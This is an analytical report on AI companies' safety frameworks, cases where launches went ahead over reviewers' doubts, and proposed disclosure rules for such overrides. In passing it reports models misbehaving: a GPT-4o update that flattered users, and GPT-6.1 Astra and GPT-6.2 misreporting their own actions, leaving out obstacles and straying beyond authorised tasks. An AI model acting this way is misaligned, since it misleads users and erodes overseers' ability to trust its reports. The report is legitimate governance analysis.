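On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, a security standard it was about to apply to its most capable models. The standard is a set of defences against people who try to steal a model's weights. It had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee secretly working for a foreign government. The new version, 2.2, excluded all sophisticated insiders.

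Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to the systems that process the model weights. After the change, the standard still covered an employee in an unrelated department but no longer covered an engineer whose job involved the weights.

Anthropic explained the change by saying that the standard addressed the danger of large numbers of people getting help with weapons. It argued that people were more likely to get that help through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from a stolen copy of the model, and that the few employees who could steal the weights made little difference to the danger. This is a fair argument about likelihood, but a thief can pass one stolen copy to any number of people, and the excluded employees are the ones best placed to take it.

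Anthropic publicly announced the change, calling it a minor revision, so a careful reader could have known of it about a week before the launch. Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether its security staff agreed. If they thought the models could not meet the older standard, the revision meant Anthropic did not have to overrule them.

Anthropic's rule on policy changes is now stricter than OpenAI's. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, while OpenAI's companion policy allows 30 days afterwards. Anthropic's board must also approve each change in consultation with the Trust, so both should learn of any lowered standard before anyone relies on it.

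Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists broader criticisms from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. One is that version 3 of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. The policy still contains some commitments to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it must hold back until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. An executive who launched without that argument in that situation would break the policy, but Anthropic itself judges whether it is that far ahead.

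Calvin also objected to Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a separate, weaker document that the company uses to comply with California's law. The framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy, such as the promise to inform the board, might therefore not break the law. Amodei replied with examples of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including a delay to its Mythos model. These examples are good evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up revenue, but they have little bearing on who must be told about an objection.

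### OpenAI's board and its papers

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, a trial version from December 2023, had the Safety Advisory Group send its reports to the company's leadership and the board at the same time. Leadership made the decision, and the board could reverse it. The board would therefore already have the group's advice if the chief executive rejected it. Anthropic has never promised disclosure that early.

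The 2025 version drops the simultaneous delivery. The board can still reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, but directors can use these powers only if they know there is something to ask about.

OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, along with the scope and results of its tests. Read generously, this promise requires OpenAI to explain why leadership disagreed with its advisers when it overrode them, but a company lawyer could argue that OpenAI need only publish why leadership thought the risk acceptable, without mentioning the advisory group. Restoring the 2023 rule on the board's papers would be a small change to the framework's next version.

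Since October 2025 some of the committee's authority has rested on more than OpenAI's own policy. In that month OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of its nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
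- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and receives the safety information that its directors receive.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.

Because OpenAI's framework lets leadership override its safety reviewers, an overseer most needs the power to halt a release that the framework permits. The conditions that Jennings announced do not require OpenAI to tell the committee when leadership has rejected the reviewers' advice. The chair has the right to see what the company's directors see, but that does not help if the chief executive keeps the rejection from the directors too. Anthropic's position is nearly the reverse, since its overseers are entitled to the internal criticism of each Risk Report but have no explicit power over most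 launches.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind gives the final decision to an internal review body. Under the 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a critical capability level can become generally available only after the appropriate governance body finds its safety case adequate. An executive who launches over that body's refusal violates the framework. But the members of these bodies belong to the company and don't have to tell anyone outside it when they disagree with the specialists who tested the model. Google DeepMind also says it aims to tell governments about unmitigated risks, but this is of limited use here because a body that has just approved a safety case believes the risk is under control.

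Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) has staff make a positive case, and the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on a recommendation for deployment. An executive who wants to launch a disputed model therefore has a reason to press staff for a positive case, as Thiokol's most senior manager pressed its head of engineering before the Challenger launch.

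Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, has product teams and other reviewers assess the remaining risk. A leadership team then asks for more tests, requires further safeguards or approves the release. xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, from August 2025, makes employees called "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. It does not separate those who recommend from those who decide, so an xAI executive could go ahead despite an employee's warning without overriding a formal recommendation.

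### How outsiders graded the policies

Independent graders have found these documents weak overall. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. The companies earned between 8% and 35% of the available marks. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have earned only 52%, so the companies cannot reach a high standard just by copying one another.

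The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, eight outside experts judged companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. Because each overall grade combines all six areas, it is only a rough guide to a company's performance in any one of them. Both gradings were made before Anthropic dropped its promise to inform the board before moving forward.

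In the table below, "not stated" means that the company's framework contains no specific promise on the point. Directors may have further powers under company law.

| Developer and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | When an overseer learns of it | When the public learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Staff draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it; no formal recommendation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with board and Trust approval if marginal risk plays a major role | Not stated | "Promptly" after the executives approve a Risk Report | In a Risk Report every three to six months, without the internal feedback |
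| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or someone the chief executive names | The board; its safety committee can also halt a release | No fixed time, but the committee can demand reports | OpenAI promises its reasoning for major deployments, with no deadline |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Not stated | Not stated, apart from an aim to tell governments of some unmitigated risks | Not stated |
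| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff who make the case for deployment | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | Product teams and other reviewers | A leadership team | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

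## How disputed safety reviews at AI launches became known

AI companies seldom have to announce that an executive rejected the reviewers' advice. Most of what outsiders know about such disputes comes from employees who spoke to journalists, directors who fell out with management, and lawsuits. Few of the known cases are clear overrides. In others, the developer skipped or rushed a required review, or merely published a report late.

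### Google's Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on March 21, 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) describes the weeks before the launch, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. Google had asked employees to try the chatbot. One found that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another thought its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message group and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the note.

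Google also conducted a formal safety review of Bard, separate from the complaints in a message group. In March, members of the team that applied the company's AI principles to its products wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. According to Bloomberg's sources, the team's leader, Jen Gennai, overruled the evaluation, and Bard launched shortly afterwards.

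Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Both versions describe an override, because the reviewers had said Bard was not ready and someone with authority went ahead anyway. But if the leaders read only Gennai's revised analysis, they may not have seen the reviewers' verdict. A board that asked for the "final assessment" could miss it in the same way.

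Google had also been lowering its standards. In December 2022, Gennai told the team that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Engineers still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Two employees said that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products, which would mean that most teams could skip a review without breaking any rule.

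The public learned of the override on April 7, 17 days after Bard's launch, when The New York Times reported that two reviewers had tried to stop it. Bloomberg published more detail on April 19, 29 days after the launch. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority, and it kept Bard running. Some of its ethics staff said speaking up had become futile, and they blamed pressure from management rather than the risk that outsiders would read their advice.

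### An allegation against Meta

A second possible override became known through a court case. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved giving minors access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). New Mexico's attorney general had obtained the documents while suing Meta, and they became public on January 26, 2026.

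The state alleges that Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, rejected its integrity staff's recommendations. One employee wrote in a message that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the AI features off, but that the AI group's leaders had resisted. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Zuckerberg did oppose "explicit" conversations with minors. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the state had relied on selective information and portrayed the company inaccurately.

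If the state is right, Meta launched without a safeguard its staff had asked for. That would be an override if the staff had made the safeguard a condition of launching. The messages are better evidence than an anonymous interview because they were written at the time, but the state chose which ones to quote.

### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies had established the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for several models, including GPT-4.

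In late 2022, Microsoft tested a chatbot for its Bing search engine on users in India. Futurism reported that by late November, more than two months before the chatbot launched in the West, some of them were describing its strange behaviour on Microsoft's own question forum. *The New Yorker* later found that Microsoft had released an early version of the technology in India without completing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the requirement was "completely ignored". The review was therefore bypassed, and the test counts as a launch in the sense used here because people outside both companies were using the chatbot.

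OpenAI's board learned of "the breach" in India by chance, when an employee asked one director, Tasha McCauley, whether she knew about it as she was leaving a meeting. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, according to a magazine passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*.

The test became public long before the bypass did. In February 2023 the Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India appeared to have met Sydney months earlier. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft had not initially revealed the Indian test. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that the joint board had not approved it. Microsoft disputed this at the time, saying that the test had not used OpenAI's models. Later reporting supports Kokotajlo. *The Fall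 and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which also describes a test of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval.

Microsoft's statement to the British government could still be accurate. If the joint board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the wider release, the companies did use their procedure for that model. But readers could not have told from the statement that an early version had reached the public before that review.

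A review might also have been useful because the Indian complaints gave Microsoft more than two months' warning of behaviour that it had to curb within days of the Western launch. OpenAI had separately warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot too soon, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report summarised by Business Today (2023). Microsoft released it in February anyway, and the public learned of the warning about four months later. This was not an override as defined here, because a supplier's warning is not the developer's own safety review.

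### What OpenAI's directors were told

Around the time of the Indian test, Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one, according to Hagey's account. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* cites *The New Yorker* as reporting that the unapproved features included the most controversial ones.

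These accounts do not establish that OpenAI launched the unapproved features, so they are not evidence of an override. They do suggest that a chief executive's summary can be a poor substitute for the reviewers' documents. Toner could correct the summary because she had the authority to request the documents and thought to do so. Fortune (2024) reported that she and McCauley had left the board by May 2024 and argued in *The Economist* that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself.

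Another dispute surfaced in court. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its charitable purpose. In a video deposition shown in court on May 6, 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced on November 6, 2023.

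Murati was testifying under penalty of perjury, so her account carries more weight than an anonymous one, though she now runs a rival AI company. OpenAI has argued that the lawsuit is mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor to Musk's company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That is a reason to be cautious about Musk's case, but it does not address her claim. If her account is right, an executive misdescribed the rule on which models needed a review. The review was bypassed only if the model required it and launched without it, and her answer does not establish whether that happened.

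### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. In July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the required evaluations into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

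A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who ran the tests, gave the Post a milder account. He said the week was "squeezed" but long enough. In April he had agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. The team practised its procedures in advance and booked human evaluators in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

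OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for staff. She said OpenAI had held back some features for more safety work and would allow more time in future. The member of the preparedness team said the company was "rethinking our whole way of doing it".

Both sides agree that the GPT-4o tests took a week and that the schedule was tight, but they disagree about whether a week was enough. An outsider would need the test plan to judge. Employees had expected the model to pass, and there is no sign that the advisory group recommended against the launch. The review was therefore shortened rather than overridden.

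The fallback plan is the most encouraging part, because reviewers can object more easily when the alternative is launching last month's version of the model rather than nothing. But the plan could help only if the tests found a problem in the time available, and rushing them made that less likely.

The public learned of GPT-4o's compressed testing schedule, and of the complaints about it, 60 days after the launch. OpenAI published its own account of the tests in the model's system card 27 days later, on August 8.

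### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In the days that followed, OpenAI said in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It then explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how the fault had arisen and why it had launched the update despite some testers' doubts.

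To train an update, OpenAI gives the model prompts and scores its replies using several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct or safe. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

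Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff spent a lot of time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of these testers explicitly reported flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process included no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and a tester who disliked the model's personality could not block one.

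OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to withhold an update that had passed its tests. It chose to launch, mainly because users in the trial had responded well. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote. It now thinks the testers had noticed something that its measurements missed.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to limit the effects, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its full explanation on Friday, May 2, eight days after the rollout began.

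Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results priority over the vibe checks. That fairly describes how the company weighed its evidence. But OpenAI does not say that any tester recommended against the launch, and "slightly off" falls well short of a recommendation. Based on OpenAI's account, the update was not an override, though it is the closest any developer in these cases came to voluntarily disclosing one.

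Telling the board beforehand probably would not have stopped the update either. If OpenAI had told its directors on April 23 that the test results were good, the trial users were pleased and a few testers had vague misgivings, most directors would have let the update proceed. On that evidence, their decision would have been reasonable. The later account was more useful because by then people knew what the testers had sensed.

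The episode therefore gives real support to those who favour later disclosure. The fault showed itself within two days, and OpenAI could withdraw the update in one. The explanation also came with promises that outsiders can check. OpenAI said it would:

- treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements look good
- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
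- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The circumstances were unusually favourable to disclosure. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it explained its decision only after the result had publicly embarrassed it. If the testers had been uneasy about something that users enjoyed or could not see, the same decision might well have stayed private. Withdrawing the update quickly did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice that weekend.

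### Late reports with no known override

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. It still had not published one on April 9, when *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) pointed out that Google had publicly promised such reports. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish one for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar commitments to the G7 later that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

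A Google spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also taken weeks to publish a system card for its Deep Research tool.

There is no evidence that Google's reviewers objected to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A late report is a different failure from an override, and can happen simply because nobody finished the document. It still makes an override harder to detect, because outsiders cannot compare a launch decision with test results they have not seen. California's law would now require a large developer to publish at least a summary by launch.

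Anthropic's delay over Claude Opus 4.6 was shorter and less serious. It launched the model with a system card on February 5, 2026, and five days later published a separate report on sabotage risk, which covers how a model might pursue its own goals against its developer's wishes. Anthropic had judged that the model did not cross the threshold at which its policy required such an analysis. But it admitted that crossing the threshold was getting harder to rule out and that its judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. For that reason, it had already promised when it launched the previous model to write sabotage reports for more capable successors.

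By Anthropic's account, the promise set no date, so the report was late only in that it came after the launch. The report is a good example of a company disclosing doubts about its own conclusion, but Anthropic did not say that anyone had rejected a reviewer's advice.

### Launches that OpenAI held back

A company has less to hide when it follows its reviewers' advice. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not accurately report its own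 actions in some tests and was more deceptive than its predecessor.

Jain also explained the trade-off, saying that a model that keeps strictly to its instructions may give up at the first obstacle, and that Astra was less prone to this "laziness" than earlier models. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the faults and to use the same base model for later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, so even this disclosure may not have been entirely voluntary.

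Fifty days later, OpenAI published a system card for the next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes this finding and praises some of the card's admissions. The weakness resembles one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, although it may be much milder. The published finding does not show whether any reviewer thought it should have blocked the launch.

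OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT, which would let adults have erotic conversations with the chatbot, is a more complicated case because advisers did object. The company hoped to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026. In January, members of its well-being council, a panel of experts in fields such as psychology, warned that users might become emotionally attached to the chatbot and that children might get access. One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The council was unanimously opposed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

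Figures supported the worry about children. At one stage of testing, OpenAI's age-estimation system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. At that error rate, the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults.

The Wall Street Journal reported the council's objections in March. OpenAI had by then delayed the feature but still planned to release it, according to NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*. Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* reports that OpenAI confirmed later that month that the project was "on hold" while the company studied the long-term effects of erotic conversations. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

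OpenAI did not launch the feature, so it did not override anyone. The council was also an outside advisory panel, so its opposition might not have counted as a safety review's recommendation. But this is the only case here in which the public heard of a serious objection while the company could still change its plans, and it then did. Publicity may have helped, but there were other pressures too. Investors doubted that the feature was worth the risk, some employees thought it conflicted with OpenAI's mission, and the company was already dropping side projects to concentrate on tools for work.

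### How long outsiders waited

For the two late reports, the table gives the date the developer published the missing document. For the other cases, it gives the date the public could first learn of the dispute or the missing review.

| Case | Type | Launch | Public learned | Delay | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Bypass | By late November 2022 | June 2024 | About 18 months | Former OpenAI researcher |
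| Google's Bard | Override | March 21, 2023 | April 7, 2023 | 17 days | Press report |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Possible bypass | Announced November 6, 2023 | By May 6, 2026 | Up to 30 months | Court testimony |
| GPT-4o | Shortened review | May 13, 2024 | July 2024 | 60 days | Employees and other insiders |
| Meta's AI companions | Alleged override | Unclear | January 26, 2026 | Unclear | Documents in a lawsuit |
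| ChatGPT update | Testers' doubts, no known formal objection | April 24, 2025 | May 2, 2025 | 8 days | OpenAI's own account |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late report | March 25, 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks | Google's model card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Late report | February 5, 2026 | February 10, 2026 | 5 days | Anthropic's sabotage report |

A mandatory 30-day disclosure deadline would have made a large difference in India, but it would not have changed when the public learned of the disputed Bard review. It might still have produced a better record of the Bard decision, including whether senior leaders saw the reviewers' verdict. Newspapers had to piece that together from conflicting accounts.

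The longer delays left overseers with little to decide. When Microsoft's bypass of the review in India became public, GPT-4 had been on general release for more than a year and OpenAI had launched its successor. Ordering Microsoft to complete the review would have been useless by then. The disclosure mattered mainly as evidence about whether the companies would follow their own procedures next time.

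### Why the cases cannot give a rate

These cases cannot show how often AI companies override their reviewers, because outsiders can count only the overrides that became public. If two are known, for example, the true total is about four when half of all overrides eventually become public, and about a hundred when only one in fifty does. Outsiders also do not know how many launches received an adverse recommendation.

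The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Half the rows in the table involve OpenAI. It may ignore its reviewers more than its rivals do, but the number may also be high because more of its disputes became public. Its board and chief executive fought publicly, many safety researchers left and were willing to talk, and a lawsuit put its former executives under oath. A company with loyal staff and no such lawsuit could have overridden its reviewers more often without appearing in the table.

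A bad outcome after launch also gives employees more reason to leak a warning and journalists more reason to print it. When an executive overrides the reviewers and nothing goes wrong, there is little to report. The known cases therefore probably make reviewers look more accurate than they are, so these cases cannot show whether overridden reviewers are right often enough to justify a pause before launch.

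The public is probably even less likely to learn of decisions to follow the reviewers' advice. GPT-6.1 Astra made the news because people were expecting it. If a reviewer persuades an executive to drop a feature that nobody outside the company has heard of, the public will probably never know. Counting only the known disputes would therefore exaggerate how often executives overrule reviewers.

The delays in the table are also likely to be too short because the table leaves out overrides that are not yet public, such as any from last month that will not come to light until 2029. If every override took 30 months to surface, an observer in December 2026 would know of none from launches after June 2024, and might wrongly conclude that the companies had stopped overriding safety reviews.

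## How a disclosure rule could be written and evaded

Outsiders learn of overrides mostly through leaks and lawsuits, often long after the launch. A rule could make disclosure routine, but only if outsiders could tell whether a developer had obeyed it. This is hard to tell because executives influence the reviews, the standards and the names the company gives its releases.

### What triggers the duty

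A duty to give notice can depend on somebody's judgement or on a plain fact. For internal auditors, who check how well an organisation manages its risks and report to its board, it depends on judgement. Standard 11.5 of the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) applies when the head of audit concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation's own limits allow. The head of audit must discuss this with senior management and, if that does not resolve it, take it to the board. The standard sets no deadline and gives the auditor no power to stop anything.

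The earlier 2017 version of the IIA's *Standard 2600* covered any risk that "may be unacceptable to the organization". The newer wording is easier to check because it refers to a limit the organisation has already set, but most AI developers have not set one. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety frameworks, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The auditors' procedure also works badly when the chief executive overrode the review, because the auditor must first discuss the decision with whoever made it.

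A disclosure rule could require a developer to give notice whenever someone with authority approved a launch that its reviewers had recommended against, or that didn't meet a condition they had set. This trigger is factual, so nobody would have to agree that the danger was serious. But it would also cover trivial disputes, such as a reviewer's request for a clearer warning label. The rule could exclude these by counting only conditions that the reviewers had marked as necessary for release.

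### Who hears first

A rule can require developers to inform different audiences at different times. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for models that developers use in their own research and engineering. Regulators and trusted outside evaluators would get the sensitive details, and the public would get a summary. The paper suggests telling auditors and regulators first how an internal model relates to the company's public ones, then telling the public after a short delay. It doesn't discuss overrides, but the same order would let a regulator act on an objection before attackers could read it.

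They also acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify what a developer reports about its internal models, and that pressure to publish may discourage a company from examining itself closely. But they think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written report can be used against them later. That is less reassuring for overrides, because an executive who conceals one leaves no false statement for outsiders to find.

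Someone inside the company therefore needs to be able to tell the board without the executive's permission. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that part-time directors depend on what executives tell them, and that auditors independent of management could correct this. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents. An engineer whose manager threatened to fire them for objecting to a release could also go to the auditors, who would take the case to the board.

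Schuett accepts that auditors would add friction and might delay a release by weeks or months, that few people know both AI and auditing, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. The last problem matters most here, because the executive with the most influence may also be the one who overrode the reviewers. Letting only the board appoint and dismiss the head of audit would help. Developers have been slow to adopt internal audit, and Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks a zero for it.

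### How long the overseer has

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal procedure for staff who disagree with one of its established positions (NRC 2023). An employee or contractor files a "differing professional opinion", and the agency consults them in setting up a panel of employees who know the subject. The panel reports to a senior official, who decides and must explain the decision. The employee can then appeal to the agency's top official or, in some cases, to its commissioners. Throughout, the employee also has the right to go to the inspector general or to Congress.

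The NRC aims to decide an employee's dispute within 135 business days and any appeal within another 77, about ten months in total. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that major frontier models appear roughly every 110 days, so a developer could release two more models before such a dispute ended. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) argues that even the NRC must hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources". The procedure also leaves the first decision to a senior official of the agency whose position the employee is disputing.

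The NRC explains that a separate process, called non-concurrence, covers documents still in draft. This is closer to an objection before launch, but the records do not seem to reach Congress automatically. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the NRC for, among other things, the non-concurrences its staff had filed while it was rewriting its regulations. A disclosure rule should require that such records be sent without a request.

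An overseer of an AI launch has a smaller question to answer than an NRC panel, because it only has to decide whether to hold the launch while someone finds out who is right. The NRC makes a similar distinction by telling senior officials to act on an opinion that appears to have immediate safety significance or bears directly on a pending decision. Five days might be enough for a board to read the documents and question both sides. If the board still had doubts, it could extend the standstill period once, by ten days, to get outside advice. If it said nothing, the launch could go ahead, so that an inattentive board would not block it by accident.

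The five days should start when the overseer receives the complete notice. Otherwise, a developer could send a one-line notice and supply the evidence on the last afternoon. Short fixed pauses are feasible. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test its Mythos Preview model for misalignment before using it widely inside the company, though the pause was for the company's own testing, not for an overseer's review.

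### What the notice says

The auditors' standard is more useful for deciding what to disclose than when to disclose it. Under its guidance, the record should describe the risk, the reason for concern and management's reason for not acting, and should give the date of the discussion and the name of the person who accepted the risk. For an override, the developer should also attach the reviewers' recommendation in their own words and state which safeguards are missing and how many people will get access. The disclosure rule should also copy the ban on altering reviews that accompanies the American deadlines for disclosing disputes over drugs.

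The public version can be much shorter. It could state that an override took place, what kind of risk worried the reviewers, why the executive disagreed and whether the overseer objected. It could leave out the reviewers' names and anything that would help an attacker.

Company lawyers will probably want even the private version to contain as little as possible. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that evidence a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly may help to prove negligence in court. A fixed form with compulsory answers would limit how much the lawyers could remove, but a cautious reviewer could still write less in the first place.

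### Emergencies

Waiting is sometimes more dangerous than launching. Suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw in a model already in use. The replacement model fixes the flaw, but reviewers think it is too weak in another respect. A five-day pause before launch would give the criminals five more days to exploit the flaw.

An emergency clause could let the developer launch at once if it sent the overseer the full notice within 24 hours, with written reasons for not waiting. Permission would lapse after ten days unless the overseer renewed it. Stating the limit in hours avoids the vagueness of the American law on covert action. The clause should explicitly exclude a rival's release as an emergency, or it would soon cover most launches. It should never cover the release of a model's weights, because the developer could not take them back when the permission lapsed.

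### Who finds a breach, and what follows

Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent outside party review whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The reviewer would not object to an override that the framework allows. But if the developer also committed in its framework to report every override, the reviewer could compare each launch decision with the notices the developer had sent.

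Suppose a developer made twelve launches in a year and concealed overrides in two of them. A reviewer who read the files of four launches, chosen at random, would have about a 58% chance of picking at least one of the two. Reading all twelve would raise that to 100% and would not be much work for so few launches. In either case, the reviewer could find an override only if it had left a trace in the file.

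Homewood and colleagues write that these reviews can leak sensitive information, take money and staff time, and produce wrong results, including lenient ones from reviewers who want to keep a client. Vague commitments can reduce the reviews to box-ticking, and employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation. Leaks are a smaller worry here, since checking launch files requires no access to a model's weights. Private interviews would help reduce the fear of retaliation, and staff sometimes tell outside reviewers things they have kept from their managers.

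Timing is a bigger limitation. Even the most thorough version Homewood and colleagues describe happens once a year, so a breach in January might go undiscovered until the following winter. Internal auditors could respond sooner. Gomez and colleagues suggest unscheduled reviews when a company deploys a model without the required safety sign-off, but these "rapid" reviews take six to eight weeks. Either method can catch a developer that broke the rule, but probably not before the launch.

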